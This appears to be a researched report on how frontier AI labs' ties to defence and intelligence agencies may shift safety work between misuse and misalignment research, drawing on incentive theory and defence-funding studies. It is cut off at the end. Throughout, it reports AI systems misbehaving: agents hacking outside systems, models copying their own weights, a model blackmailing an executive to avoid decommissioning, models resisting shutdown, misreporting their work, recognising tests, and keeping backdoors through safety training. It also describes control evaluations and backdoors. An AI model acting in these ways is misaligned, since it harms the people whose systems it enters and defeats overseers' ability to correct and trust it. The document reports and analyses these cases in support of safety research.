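# How ties to national security agencies shape the safety priorities of AI labs

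## The question and the forms that government ties take

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their safety work covers several jobs with little in common. Some staff stop customers from getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, some guard the models against theft, and others study whether a model will do what its makers intended when no adversary is involved. Since 2024 these companies have also grown close to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, which buy their models, test them before release and brief company staff on foreign threats.

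The question is whether ties to national security agencies change what a lab's safety staff work on. These agencies exist to deal with adversaries such as spies, hackers and hostile armies. A lab that has them as customers may shift staff and computing power toward dangers that involve an adversary, and neglect the danger that a model behaves harmfully on its own. But labs might have made the same shift without any government contract, because their models became good at hacking and concern about this was widespread. Distinguishing the two explanations requires carefully defined terms.

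### Misuse, theft, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse happens when a person uses an AI system for a bad purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, adds the condition that the user acts against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. This condition matters when the customer is an army. If a lab's contract allows officers to plan strikes with its model, an officer who does so is not misusing it in this sense, even if outsiders think the strikes are wrong.

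Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers, as many as trillions of them, that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, explored how to protect them from a range of attackers. Shah and colleagues recommend reducing the number of employees who can access the weights on their own authority and having everyone else work through hardened interfaces. Labs have their own reasons to want government help with security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five-level scale from weights to the know-how behind them, and concluded that the top two levels might require support from the national security community.

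Misalignment means that a model pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended, with no attacker involved. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. Shah and colleagues define misalignment a little more narrowly, as harm that the system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent, but they stretch "knowingly" to include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

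Loss of control is the most extreme case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In one laboratory study the report cites, a model that had the chance copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. It would be loss of control if a model did this on the open internet and its operators could neither change the copy nor shut it down. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a misaligned model may be too weak or too well confined to do much, and a person could also deliberately direct a capable model to evade control. The report classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as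 a malfunction.

Work on one of these problems can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until labs have such methods, a rise in total safety spending is weak evidence that any particular danger has shrunk.

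### Two cases that straddle the lines

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, trains in a hidden trigger and slips the altered copy back into use. The theft is a failure of weight security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen models to its own ends. The altered model would look misaligned, behaving well until the trigger appears and then working against its user. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately built such models. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Because an attacker causes the behaviour in the theft scenario, it is not misalignment in the strict sense, but many of the same tools detect both. CNAS adds that misalignment can also arise from ordinary training, with no adversary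 present, and may get worse as models become more capable. A lab that looks only for tampering would have no reason to check for misalignment in a model that nobody had altered.

The other case is an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, which breaks into a system nobody told it to attack. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached non-public files. The agent had been assigned health research, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). In July, OpenAI models escaped isolation during a test of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To the network's owner this is a cyberattack, and a security agency would sensibly respond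 with better defences. But there was no human attacker, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in largely to misalignment. The company then tightened both its alignment requirements and its technical barriers. Such incidents concern both misuse testers, who measure hacking skill, and alignment researchers, who study why a model chose a target nobody gave it. Anyone who counts projects or papers has to decide how to classify such work, and the decision can create or erase an apparent shift in priorities.

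### Four kinds of tie

Selling to defence and intelligence agencies is the most visible tie. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A sale gives a lab revenue and a customer who can ask for changes to the product.

Government testing can tie a lab to the state without a sale. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, began as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements that let officials evaluate models before and after their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to spot threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", according to Insurance Journal (2026), which traces the arrangement to agreements that OpenAI and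 Anthropic made in 2024. The centre is civilian, but it has worked alongside the security agencies from early on. It chaired a taskforce that included the Defense Department and covered nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other areas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

A third kind of tie is access to information, through threat briefings and the security clearances needed to hear them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, obtained through a lawsuit, that provide for briefing the labs on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". Under an amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI places its own engineers inside the military. Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School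 of Government notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that these engineers reportedly hold clearances. Colleagues without clearances cannot evaluate what the engineers have learned, so this kind of influence is hard to check even from inside the company. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI firms on safety measures that it kept secret.

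Finally, people move between government and AI labs. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of federal partnerships in June 2025, is a veteran of the defence and intelligence communities and told a Washington conference that she was working on projects with both (The Washington Times (2025)). In the other direction, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, led CAISI for four days in 2026 before he "was reportedly pushed out", according to Axios.

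### From bans to contracts

OpenAI and Google went from refusing military work to competing for it in about two years. The one large rupture, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, began over permitted uses. Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's software available for "all lawful purposes". CNAS attributes the confrontation partly to different views on how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military settings. A federal judge overturned the resulting ban on Anthropic in August 2026, according to The Intercept. In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, maintained that the company remained a "supply chain risk" under a second law, and that case was still before an appeals court (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

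Anthropic's rivals kept expanding their government work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that xAI's and OpenAI's models were joining GenAI.mil, where military staff use commercial AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names cyber defence and biosecurity, two fields where the chief worry is misuse, as the main areas of growth with allied governments.

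| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" use | The Intercept |
| 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic make testing agreements with the US government | Insurance Journal |
| 2025 | Google reverses its ban on weapons and surveillance uses | The Intercept |
| July 2025 | Four labs receive Pentagon awards | CDAO |
| January 2026 | A Pentagon memorandum orders an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days | Rosen |
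| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI reportedly completes its deal for classified networks | The Intercept |
| 4 March 2026 | The Pentagon formally notifies Anthropic that it is a supply chain risk | Rosen |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces further testing agreements | Axios |
| June and July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into outside systems | Coker; OpenAI |
| 8 July 2026 | OpenAI publishes its National Security Principles | OpenAI |
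| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil | Vincent |
| September 2026 | The Pentagon has moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models | Vincent |

### What "at the expense of" could mean

People who say that security work comes at the expense of misalignment research may mean that misalignment research gets a smaller share of resources, fewer resources in total, or less influence. A hypothetical lab might have 100 safety researchers, 60 of them on misalignment, and three years later have 300, with 90 on misalignment. The share has halved, from 60% to 30%, while the number of people working on misalignment has grown by half. Which figure matters more depends on whether the problem has grown and whether computing power for experiments has kept pace with the headcount.

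A misalignment team can lose influence over release decisions even if it keeps all its staff and publishes everything it finds, because the lab could let only the results of cyber tests delay a product. Government procedure might encourage this. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and a process for choosing "trusted partners" who get early access to frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. A manager who knows that officials will assess a model's cyber capabilities has good reason to resolve concerns about them first.

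### What would show that ties caused a shift

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If ties drive priorities, a lab's work should change after a contract or testing agreement begins, and change most in the areas its government partner cares about. But the models were also changing when these agreements began. Insurance Journal reported that in the weeks before CAISI's May 2026 announcement, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials and companies with its potential to help hackers. Even a lab with no government partner would probably have moved people to work on cyber risks that spring.

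Comparing labs helps isolate the effect of government ties, because all of them faced the same advance in capabilities. Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon business while OpenAI and xAI gained ground is about the closest thing to an experiment available, but it is a poor one. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon because of convictions it already held, and those convictions presumably shape its research too. Losing a defence customer also does not end a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, and a few months is a short time for a research programme to change direction.

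It remains to estimate what work a lab would have done without the tie. This requires accounting for other pressures, some of which push labs towards work on misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, point out that California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control. Rules like these could hide a shift that a defence contract had caused. The strongest evidence would be a document, such as a budget or an email, showing that managers reassigned a team because an agency asked. Classification and commercial secrecy keep most such documents unpublished, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that none exists.

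Three positions follow from different guesses about what those papers would contain. The first is that ties crowd out misalignment work, because staff, computing power and managers' attention go to the partner's problems first. The second is that ties add resources and a demanding customer. Government researchers have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, CyberScoop reported, and CNAS (2026), in a May study of AI markets, expects government and enterprise buyers to be more risk averse. The third is that the labs influence the agencies, since the 2025 contracts commit the companies to help inform the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI.

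## Why a security customer might shift or support misalignment research

A reward for one kind of work can draw effort away from another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Their first example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standard exams hardly captured. The model supports the opponents if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, because the reward then shifts attention to the tested skills as well as increasing total effort.

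### When a customer can measure only one of two tasks

Suppose an employer can measure the first of two tasks exactly and the second not at all. The best rate of pay for the first task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is then

v₁ − v₂ × (c₁₂ / c₂₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer, c₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and c₂₂ is how fast the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete, c₁₂ is positive, and an employer who values both should pay less than v₁ for the first. If the unmeasured task is indispensable, the best contract may contain no bonus. The paper gives this as a reason why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, because a builder who hurries may skimp on attention to detail, which a contract can't easily specify.

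A school wants its pupils to learn everything, so it has a reason to limit its rewards for any one part of their learning. A security agency whose job is to stop hackers may place no value on a lab's other safety work (v₂ = 0). If so, it will offer the full v₁ for misuse work, and somebody else will bear any damage to misalignment research. Other customers could restore the balance by rewarding misalignment work, but they would have to know what work they were getting.

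A security customer can count the results of misuse tests, such as how many simulated break-ins a model completes or how often it refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen. Misalignment tests also produce numbers, but they are harder to interpret. In *Off Target*, CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, against less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A good score may therefore mean that a model behaves well, or only that it recognised the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at concealing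 their objectives.

Scores on misuse tests can also mislead. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. A lab could do something similar by training a model to refuse the particular requests in a known test.

The economists suggest splitting the jobs, so that one worker has strong incentives to do the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A lab could do this by giving its misalignment team a separate budget and keeping that team out of contract work. But both teams would still need computing power and the attention of the same executives, and whoever divides these would still have to choose between work that is easy to measure and work that isn't, as the teacher does.

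Work on one task may also make the other easier, in which case c₁₂ is negative and the prediction reverses. For example, once engineers have built sealed-off computer networks for hacking tests, it is easier for the lab to observe how a model behaves in them when nobody has told it to attack. A reward for the hacking tests would then lead the lab to do more misalignment work too.

### An illustrative calculation

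The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no actual lab. A lab has a safety budget B. It spends m on misuse and a on misalignment, where m + a = B, and chooses the split that maximises

w_m√m + w_a√a

The weights w_m and w_a stand for how much the lab's managers care about each kind of work, including whatever customers and regulators have made them care about. The square roots mean that each extra unit of money achieves less than the one before. Managers stop moving money when the last unit does equal good on both sides, that is, when w_m/√m = w_a/√a. Misalignment work then receives

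a = B × w_a² / (w_m² + w_a²)

With B = 100 and equal weights, misuse and misalignment work each get 50. If a security customer then doubles w_m, misuse work gets four times as much as misalignment work, because the formula squares the weights, and the split becomes 80/20. At these weights, the budget would have to grow to 250 for misalignment work to get 50 again. Misuse work would then get 200, so the entire increase of 150 would have gone to misuse work.

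Spillover from misuse work reduces the loss to misalignment research. Suppose each unit of misuse work is worth half a unit to misalignment, and the lab ignores this when it divides the money. Before the customer arrives, misalignment research gets 50 units directly and 25 indirectly, for a total of 75. Afterward, with the budget B still at 100, it gets 20 directly and 40 indirectly, for a total of 60. Raising the budget to 125 restores the total to 75, with 25 direct and 50 indirect.

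| Worth of one unit of misuse work to misalignment | Budget at which misalignment is no worse off than before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 196 |
| 0.25 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 125 |
| 1 | 100 |

These figures assume that returns follow a square root. If returns diminish faster, logarithmically, doubling the weight moves the split only to about 67/33, and a budget of 150 is enough without any spillover. Under either assumption, a customer who cares only about misuse can leave misalignment research better or worse off, depending on how much the safety budget grows and how much of the misuse work also helps with misalignment.

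Spillover can also be negative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people catch some bad intentions. CNAS warns that if government buyers penalise bad reasoning, developers have an incentive to train away the signs without removing the behaviour. If each unit of misuse work did a tenth of a unit of damage in this way, the lab in the example would need a budget of 375.

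As for budget growth, military sales have so far been small beside the labs' other income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon award is about 1.2% of one quarter's sales. That sum could still be large for a research team, but the lab need not spend it on safety. Economists have measured whether defence money enlarged or displaced other research in older industries, and their results are a better guide than this comparison.

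### What a large buyer can threaten

A lab with that much revenue could afford to lose the Pentagon as an ordinary customer, but the US government has other ways to hurt a supplier. In February 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's models. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. In March, the company's chief executive had played down the commercial damage, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected (Amodei, 2026).

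The courts have so far put no firm limit on this power. The August ruling found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated the First Amendment. But in September a split appeals court left the supply chain label in force, Nolan reports, and the company is seeking a rehearing by the full court. The government also controls exports. In June, while Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against an export control, the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

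The military also depends on the labs. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says that Claude was the first such model on the military's classified networks, and that in October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. It cites reports that the armed forces were struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The department has responded by spreading its work over several suppliers, which makes each of them easier to drop. CNAS also recommends using at least two independent developers, but its reasons are that a hidden fault in a single model could affect every system at once and that one company's model can help check another's.

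Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about permitted uses, and nothing public suggests that officials demanded a different research programme. The dispute shows only that officials have leverage. Executives at other labs now know how much a falling-out can hurt a lab, and they could decide to favour the work that officials care about without being asked. Tucker reports that in August technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

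### Secrecy and cleared staff

Secrecy probably harms misalignment research more than it harms misuse research. Labs have reasons to keep some misuse findings private whoever the customer is, because a list of ways to get hacking help from a model is useful to hackers. Misalignment research relies more on criticism from outsiders. CNAS describes a June 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave leading models access to the email of a simulated company. In one scenario, a model faced decommissioning and discovered that an executive was having an affair. Models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to offer so many cues at once. Anyone can read about the experiment and judge who was right. If Anthropic had run the same test as classified work for a customer, only a few people with clearances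 could have criticized it.

Two kinds of secrecy then reinforce each other. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that commercial confidentiality shields the developers, while military classification shields what armed forces do with the product. A halt in CAISI's publications has already reduced what outsiders can read. Results that researchers can't publish also do little for their scientific reputations, so those who care about reputation may choose other topics or employers.

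Clearances also affect who does the work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that engineers with clearances will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", but gives no numbers. US clearances generally go only to citizens, which rules out many of the researchers American labs have hired from abroad, and people who object to military work are unlikely to apply. The group that advises on classified deployments may therefore differ from the rest of the safety staff in background and opinion, even if nobody's views change.

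Whether this hurts misalignment research depends on what cleared researchers can tell their uncleared colleagues. CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in war than elsewhere, because conflict produces situations unlike anything in a model's training. A researcher who watched a model fail in war would learn something valuable, but if classification prevents them from describing the failure to those colleagues, the lab gives up a specialist's time and gains little from it.

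### The habit of looking for an adversary

Agencies that deal with spies and hackers every day may look for an enemy where there is none. This is the most speculative of the channels, because it is inferred from the agencies' purpose and there is no public record of them steering a lab's research this way. The habit could reach a lab through the threat briefings in the contracts that The Intercept obtained, or through shared committees. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of lab leaders, cloud companies and its own officials to discuss emerging capabilities, privacy and national security. Misalignment is not on that list, although "emerging capabilities" could include it.

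An investigator who expects an adversary will look for an intruder, a stolen password or a poisoned data file, but misalignment that comes from ordinary training involves none of these. CNAS gives the example of a robotic arm trained to grasp objects by human evaluators who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp, and a search for tampering would not have revealed the problem.

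Armed forces also have long experience of failures that no enemy caused. In 1991 an error in the timing software of a Patriot missile battery let a Scud through, killing 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS attributes decades of investment in testing to incidents like these. Much therefore depends on which office a lab deals with, because weapons-testing staff who know about the Patriot failures may find the idea of misalignment natural, while a counter-intelligence unit may not.

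### Why a military might pay for misalignment research

*Off Target* makes the fullest argument that security ties could help. Until recently, it says, models were too weak for armies to entrust them with much. As models improve, trust becomes the limit on their use. An intelligence model is more useful if it can read more secret data, and a planning model is more useful if it connects to command systems. A commander who grants that access has to believe the model will do what it is told. Greater capability doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets gets better at finding them.

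The argument also compares a security customer with the commercial market. Labs compete for market share on visible measures of performance, and CNAS thinks this makes it hard for them to divert researchers and computing power to a problem that may appear later. It wants federal research agencies, including the Pentagon's DARPA, to fund alignment research that companies neglect. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) adds that governments could use their purchases to signal demand for safe products, but it also says that a race for geopolitical advantage may sideline both misuse and misalignment.

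An agency that fears sabotage by a foreign service might also support misalignment research because it needs many of the methods that detect misalignment. One is the control evaluation, in which testers play the part of a model that has turned against its operators. They get the access such a model might have, for example to email or code repositories, and look for a way to do harm that the safeguards miss. This bears directly on the measurement problem because the customer can count the results, such as the share of attempts the safeguards caught, without anyone having to know what the model actually wants. A contract that required control evaluations would reward work on misalignment whose results the buyer could check.

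In the terms of the worked example, spillover is large for this sort of work and for methods of verifying what went into a model's training, but probably small for filters that block questions about pathogens. Protection against theft falls in between, because some of the barriers that stop a spy from copying a model's weights also stop the model from copying itself to outside computers.

The CNAS paper describes what military buyers ought to want, and it had support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work. But in its own AI strategy of January 2026, which the paper quotes, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A customer with that view will pay for alignment only when its absence visibly slows things down.

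### Whether an obedient model is an aligned one

A military also needs to be able to tell whether a system is aligned, and obedience is a poor substitute for alignment. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The two do overlap, however. According to CNAS, xAI's Grok 4 had a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown, which both a commander and an alignment researcher would want fixed.

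A model that never refuses an order could still deceive its operators every day by accepting orders and then doing something else. In tests on conversations that resembled real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. None of this counts as a refusal, so a refusal rate would not measure it.

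Refusals can also be what the developer intended. If a lab trains a model to decline certain surveillance tasks and an officer asks for one, the model does what the lab intended by refusing, but the officer sees a failure. Defining misalignment by the aims of "developers or users" doesn't settle whether a model is misaligned when the two disagree. Research can make a model reliably follow a set order of authority, but people have to decide whose orders come first.

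CNAS asks for more than obedience from models used in intelligence work. A model may have to withhold information from users without clearance, or deceive an enemy, but it must not carry these habits into settings where nobody has authorised them. This may be hard to achieve, because models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can become more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere, according to Anthropic research that CNAS cites. An agency that understood the difficulty would have to support some of the hardest research in the field. But if the agency judged alignment work by counting refusals, staff would concentrate on reducing them and spend less time on deception that the agency can't see.

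### The labs' influence on military safety standards

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that influence runs mainly from labs to agencies rather than the reverse. In their account, the labs' talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk has weakened safety standards that defence engineers established long ago. They call this "safety revisionism".

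Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later formalised the analysis of technological risk. Starr separated the job of estimating a risk from the job of deciding how much of it to accept. Engineers make the estimate, and in a democracy, elected representatives and regulators make the decision with the public's values in mind. Once those officials have set a threshold, engineers can express it as a number. For example, under a common industrial scale, a system at the highest safety level may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 of the times it is needed. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both jobs and give no such numbers.

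Khlaaf and West also object to how labs use terms borrowed from established engineering. In that field, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Labs have applied the term to claims about general-purpose models, for instance that a model will not try to undermine its safeguards, without specifying the use, the setting or an acceptable rate of failure. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to create a framework for evaluating such models, and Khlaaf and West criticise it for testing general capabilities when it could have started from traditional defence practice. They also cite a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

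Khlaaf and West complicate the choice between misuse and misalignment research by arguing that alignment research and general tests of dangerous capabilities are both poor substitutes for checking whether a particular system works reliably in a particular job. If they are right, a security tie could leave misalignment research untouched and still reduce safety, because neither the lab nor the agency would do this older kind of engineering.

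Khlaaf and West's comparison of lab documents with engineering standards shows plainly that the two differ, but not that the labs' rhetoric led the Pentagon to tolerate the difference. Officials who fear falling behind China might have tolerated it anyway. The January 2026 strategy, published nine months after the paper, uses the same reasoning that Khlaaf and West describe, but it doesn't show where the Pentagon got that reasoning.

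One reply is that the old standards suit systems whose behaviour is fixed. Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software and confirm what it will do. CNAS points out that this doesn't work for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Khlaaf and West respond that regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not aircraft in general. A military could likewise approve a model for one task with a stated failure rate.

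That answer works for narrow tasks with frequent, visible failures. It gets harder to apply as the required failure rate falls. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials must resemble real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its trials don't resemble real use, however many the testers run. Certifying such a model for even one military task would therefore require some of the misalignment research that Khlaaf and West regard as speculative.

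## What studies of defence research funding found

A security customer can help or harm a lab's misalignment research, depending partly on whether its money adds to what the lab would have spent anyway. Economists have asked the same question about aircraft makers, chemical companies and small engineering firms. Government funding may "crowd out" private research, when a company uses it to pay for work it would have funded itself, or "crowd in" private research, when the company spends more of its own money as a result.

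### Defence budgets and private research

Comparing industries that get a lot of defence money with industries that get little would not reliably show how the money affects private research. If governments back industries that are already thriving, private research there would have grown anyway, and the subsidy will look more effective than it is. It will look less effective than it is if governments back struggling industries.

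Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with the problem by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much public money an industry receives but has no other connection to how much research its companies want to do. They based theirs on national defence budgets. Ronald Reagan's military build-up, the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all changed American defence research spending, for reasons that had little to do with any particular industry's prospects. But a change in the defence budget affects some industries far more than others. If aerospace usually gets 40% of defence research money and textiles 1%, then when that budget rises by $1 billion, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, whatever is happening in either industry. The economists made such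 predictions for each industry, country and year, using the American and French pattern of spending, and checked whether private research rose the following year where the predicted money had risen.

The data cover 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. In the researchers' preferred estimate, a 10% increase in publicly funded research led companies in the same industry to raise their own research spending by about 5%, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 9%. For the American aerospace products industry in 2002, the estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defence research money led to another $1.9 billion of private research spending.

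In a second dataset, Moretti and colleagues followed about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015 and compared each firm before and after it received a subsidy. A 10% increase in subsidies raised a firm's own research spending by 1.2%, or about €0.85 for each public euro. Moretti and colleagues take this as evidence that subsidies don't crowd out firms' own spending. The result makes heavy crowding out unlikely, but the margin of error just includes zero, so the subsidies may not have increased the French firms' own spending at all.

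The main objection to the method is that wars bring orders as well as research money. After September 2001, an aircraft maker might have spent more on research because it expected to sell more military aircraft, even without a subsidy. Moretti and colleagues tested this by looking at defence spending on things other than research, such as equipment purchases and military wages. This spending did not predict private research, which suggests that expected orders were not driving the result, though the researchers say they can't completely rule it out.

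They offer three reasons why public money might attract private money. A laboratory or a scientist's training that the government has paid for can also serve private projects. Public money may let a firm that can't borrow enough start work it had put off. And one company's discoveries can make research more profitable for its neighbours. The first reason would apply to the sealed-off networks for hacking tests that misalignment researchers can also use. The second is less plausible for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly sales.

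The gain may also fade. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined the major changes in research funding at five American federal agencies since the Second World War to find those that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection to the state of innovation. Private research spending rose after an increase in defence research funding, but the rise later reversed. Increases in civilian funding put relatively more into basic research, and business productivity rose over the following 8 to 15 years. Increases in defence funding went mostly to development and product improvement, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years. They suggest that secrecy may be one reason, since classified results are hard for others to build on, but they allow that the benefits may take longer to appear.

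For misalignment research, this difference in the kind of work matters more than total research spending. A company could respond to a defence contract by raising its own research spending by 5% while moving half its existing researchers to military engines. Moretti and colleagues would record this as crowding in, even though the company's work on quieter airliners collapsed. Their result makes it more likely that a lab's overall research budget grows after a government contract, but it doesn't show which teams get the money.

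### Who chooses the topic

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to how funding affects the direction of research. It compares two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran side by side to give research awards to small companies. In the older kind, used for years, the Air Force specified in detail what it wanted. One call for proposals, for example, asked for a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the "Open" kind, added in 2018, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

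The researchers compared companies that narrowly won Air Force awards with companies that narrowly lost, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Three government evaluators score each proposal independently, and the money available determines the score a company needs to win. Companies just above and just below that cutoff are much alike on average, so which of them win is almost random. If the winners later do better than the losers, the award is probably the reason. The main sample consisted of 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before, and the researchers followed them until January 2023.

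| What happened after a company won | Company proposed the topic | Air Force specified the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later Defense Department contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Chance of later venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No clear effect |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, on weak evidence |
| Chance of more awards from the same programme | No effect | Up, on weak evidence |

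Awards for specified topics were larger than Open awards, at about $150,000 against $50,000, so award size does not explain the difference. The type of applicant might explain it, because the Open competition drew more companies that had never worked for the military and were based in places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues therefore looked separately at 507 companies that had applied for a specified topic and later entered the Open competition. Winning an Open award still made these companies more likely to get a military contract and to produce an original patent. Among the specified topics, the more loosely worded ones also led to more patents. Both results suggest that freedom to choose a topic mattered in itself. The effect sizes are uncertain, and one of the four authors works for the Air Force.

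The researchers' preferred explanation is that companies in the Open competition could offer the military something they were already developing for private customers. A company that won an award on a specified topic had to work on the Air Force's problem, and the solution might be of no use to anyone else. Some companies then came to rely on such awards for their income, and officials called them "SBIR mills", after the programme's initials.

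By analogy, a frontier lab that runs tests an agency has designed would learn less that is useful for its other research than a lab that can propose its own tests. An agency that wanted to support misalignment research without knowing much about it could invite proposals. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because the successful Open companies proposed technologies they could also sell to private customers, and much misalignment research has no obvious buyer. A lab free to propose anything might well propose a product instead of misalignment research.

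### Higher pay for the same people

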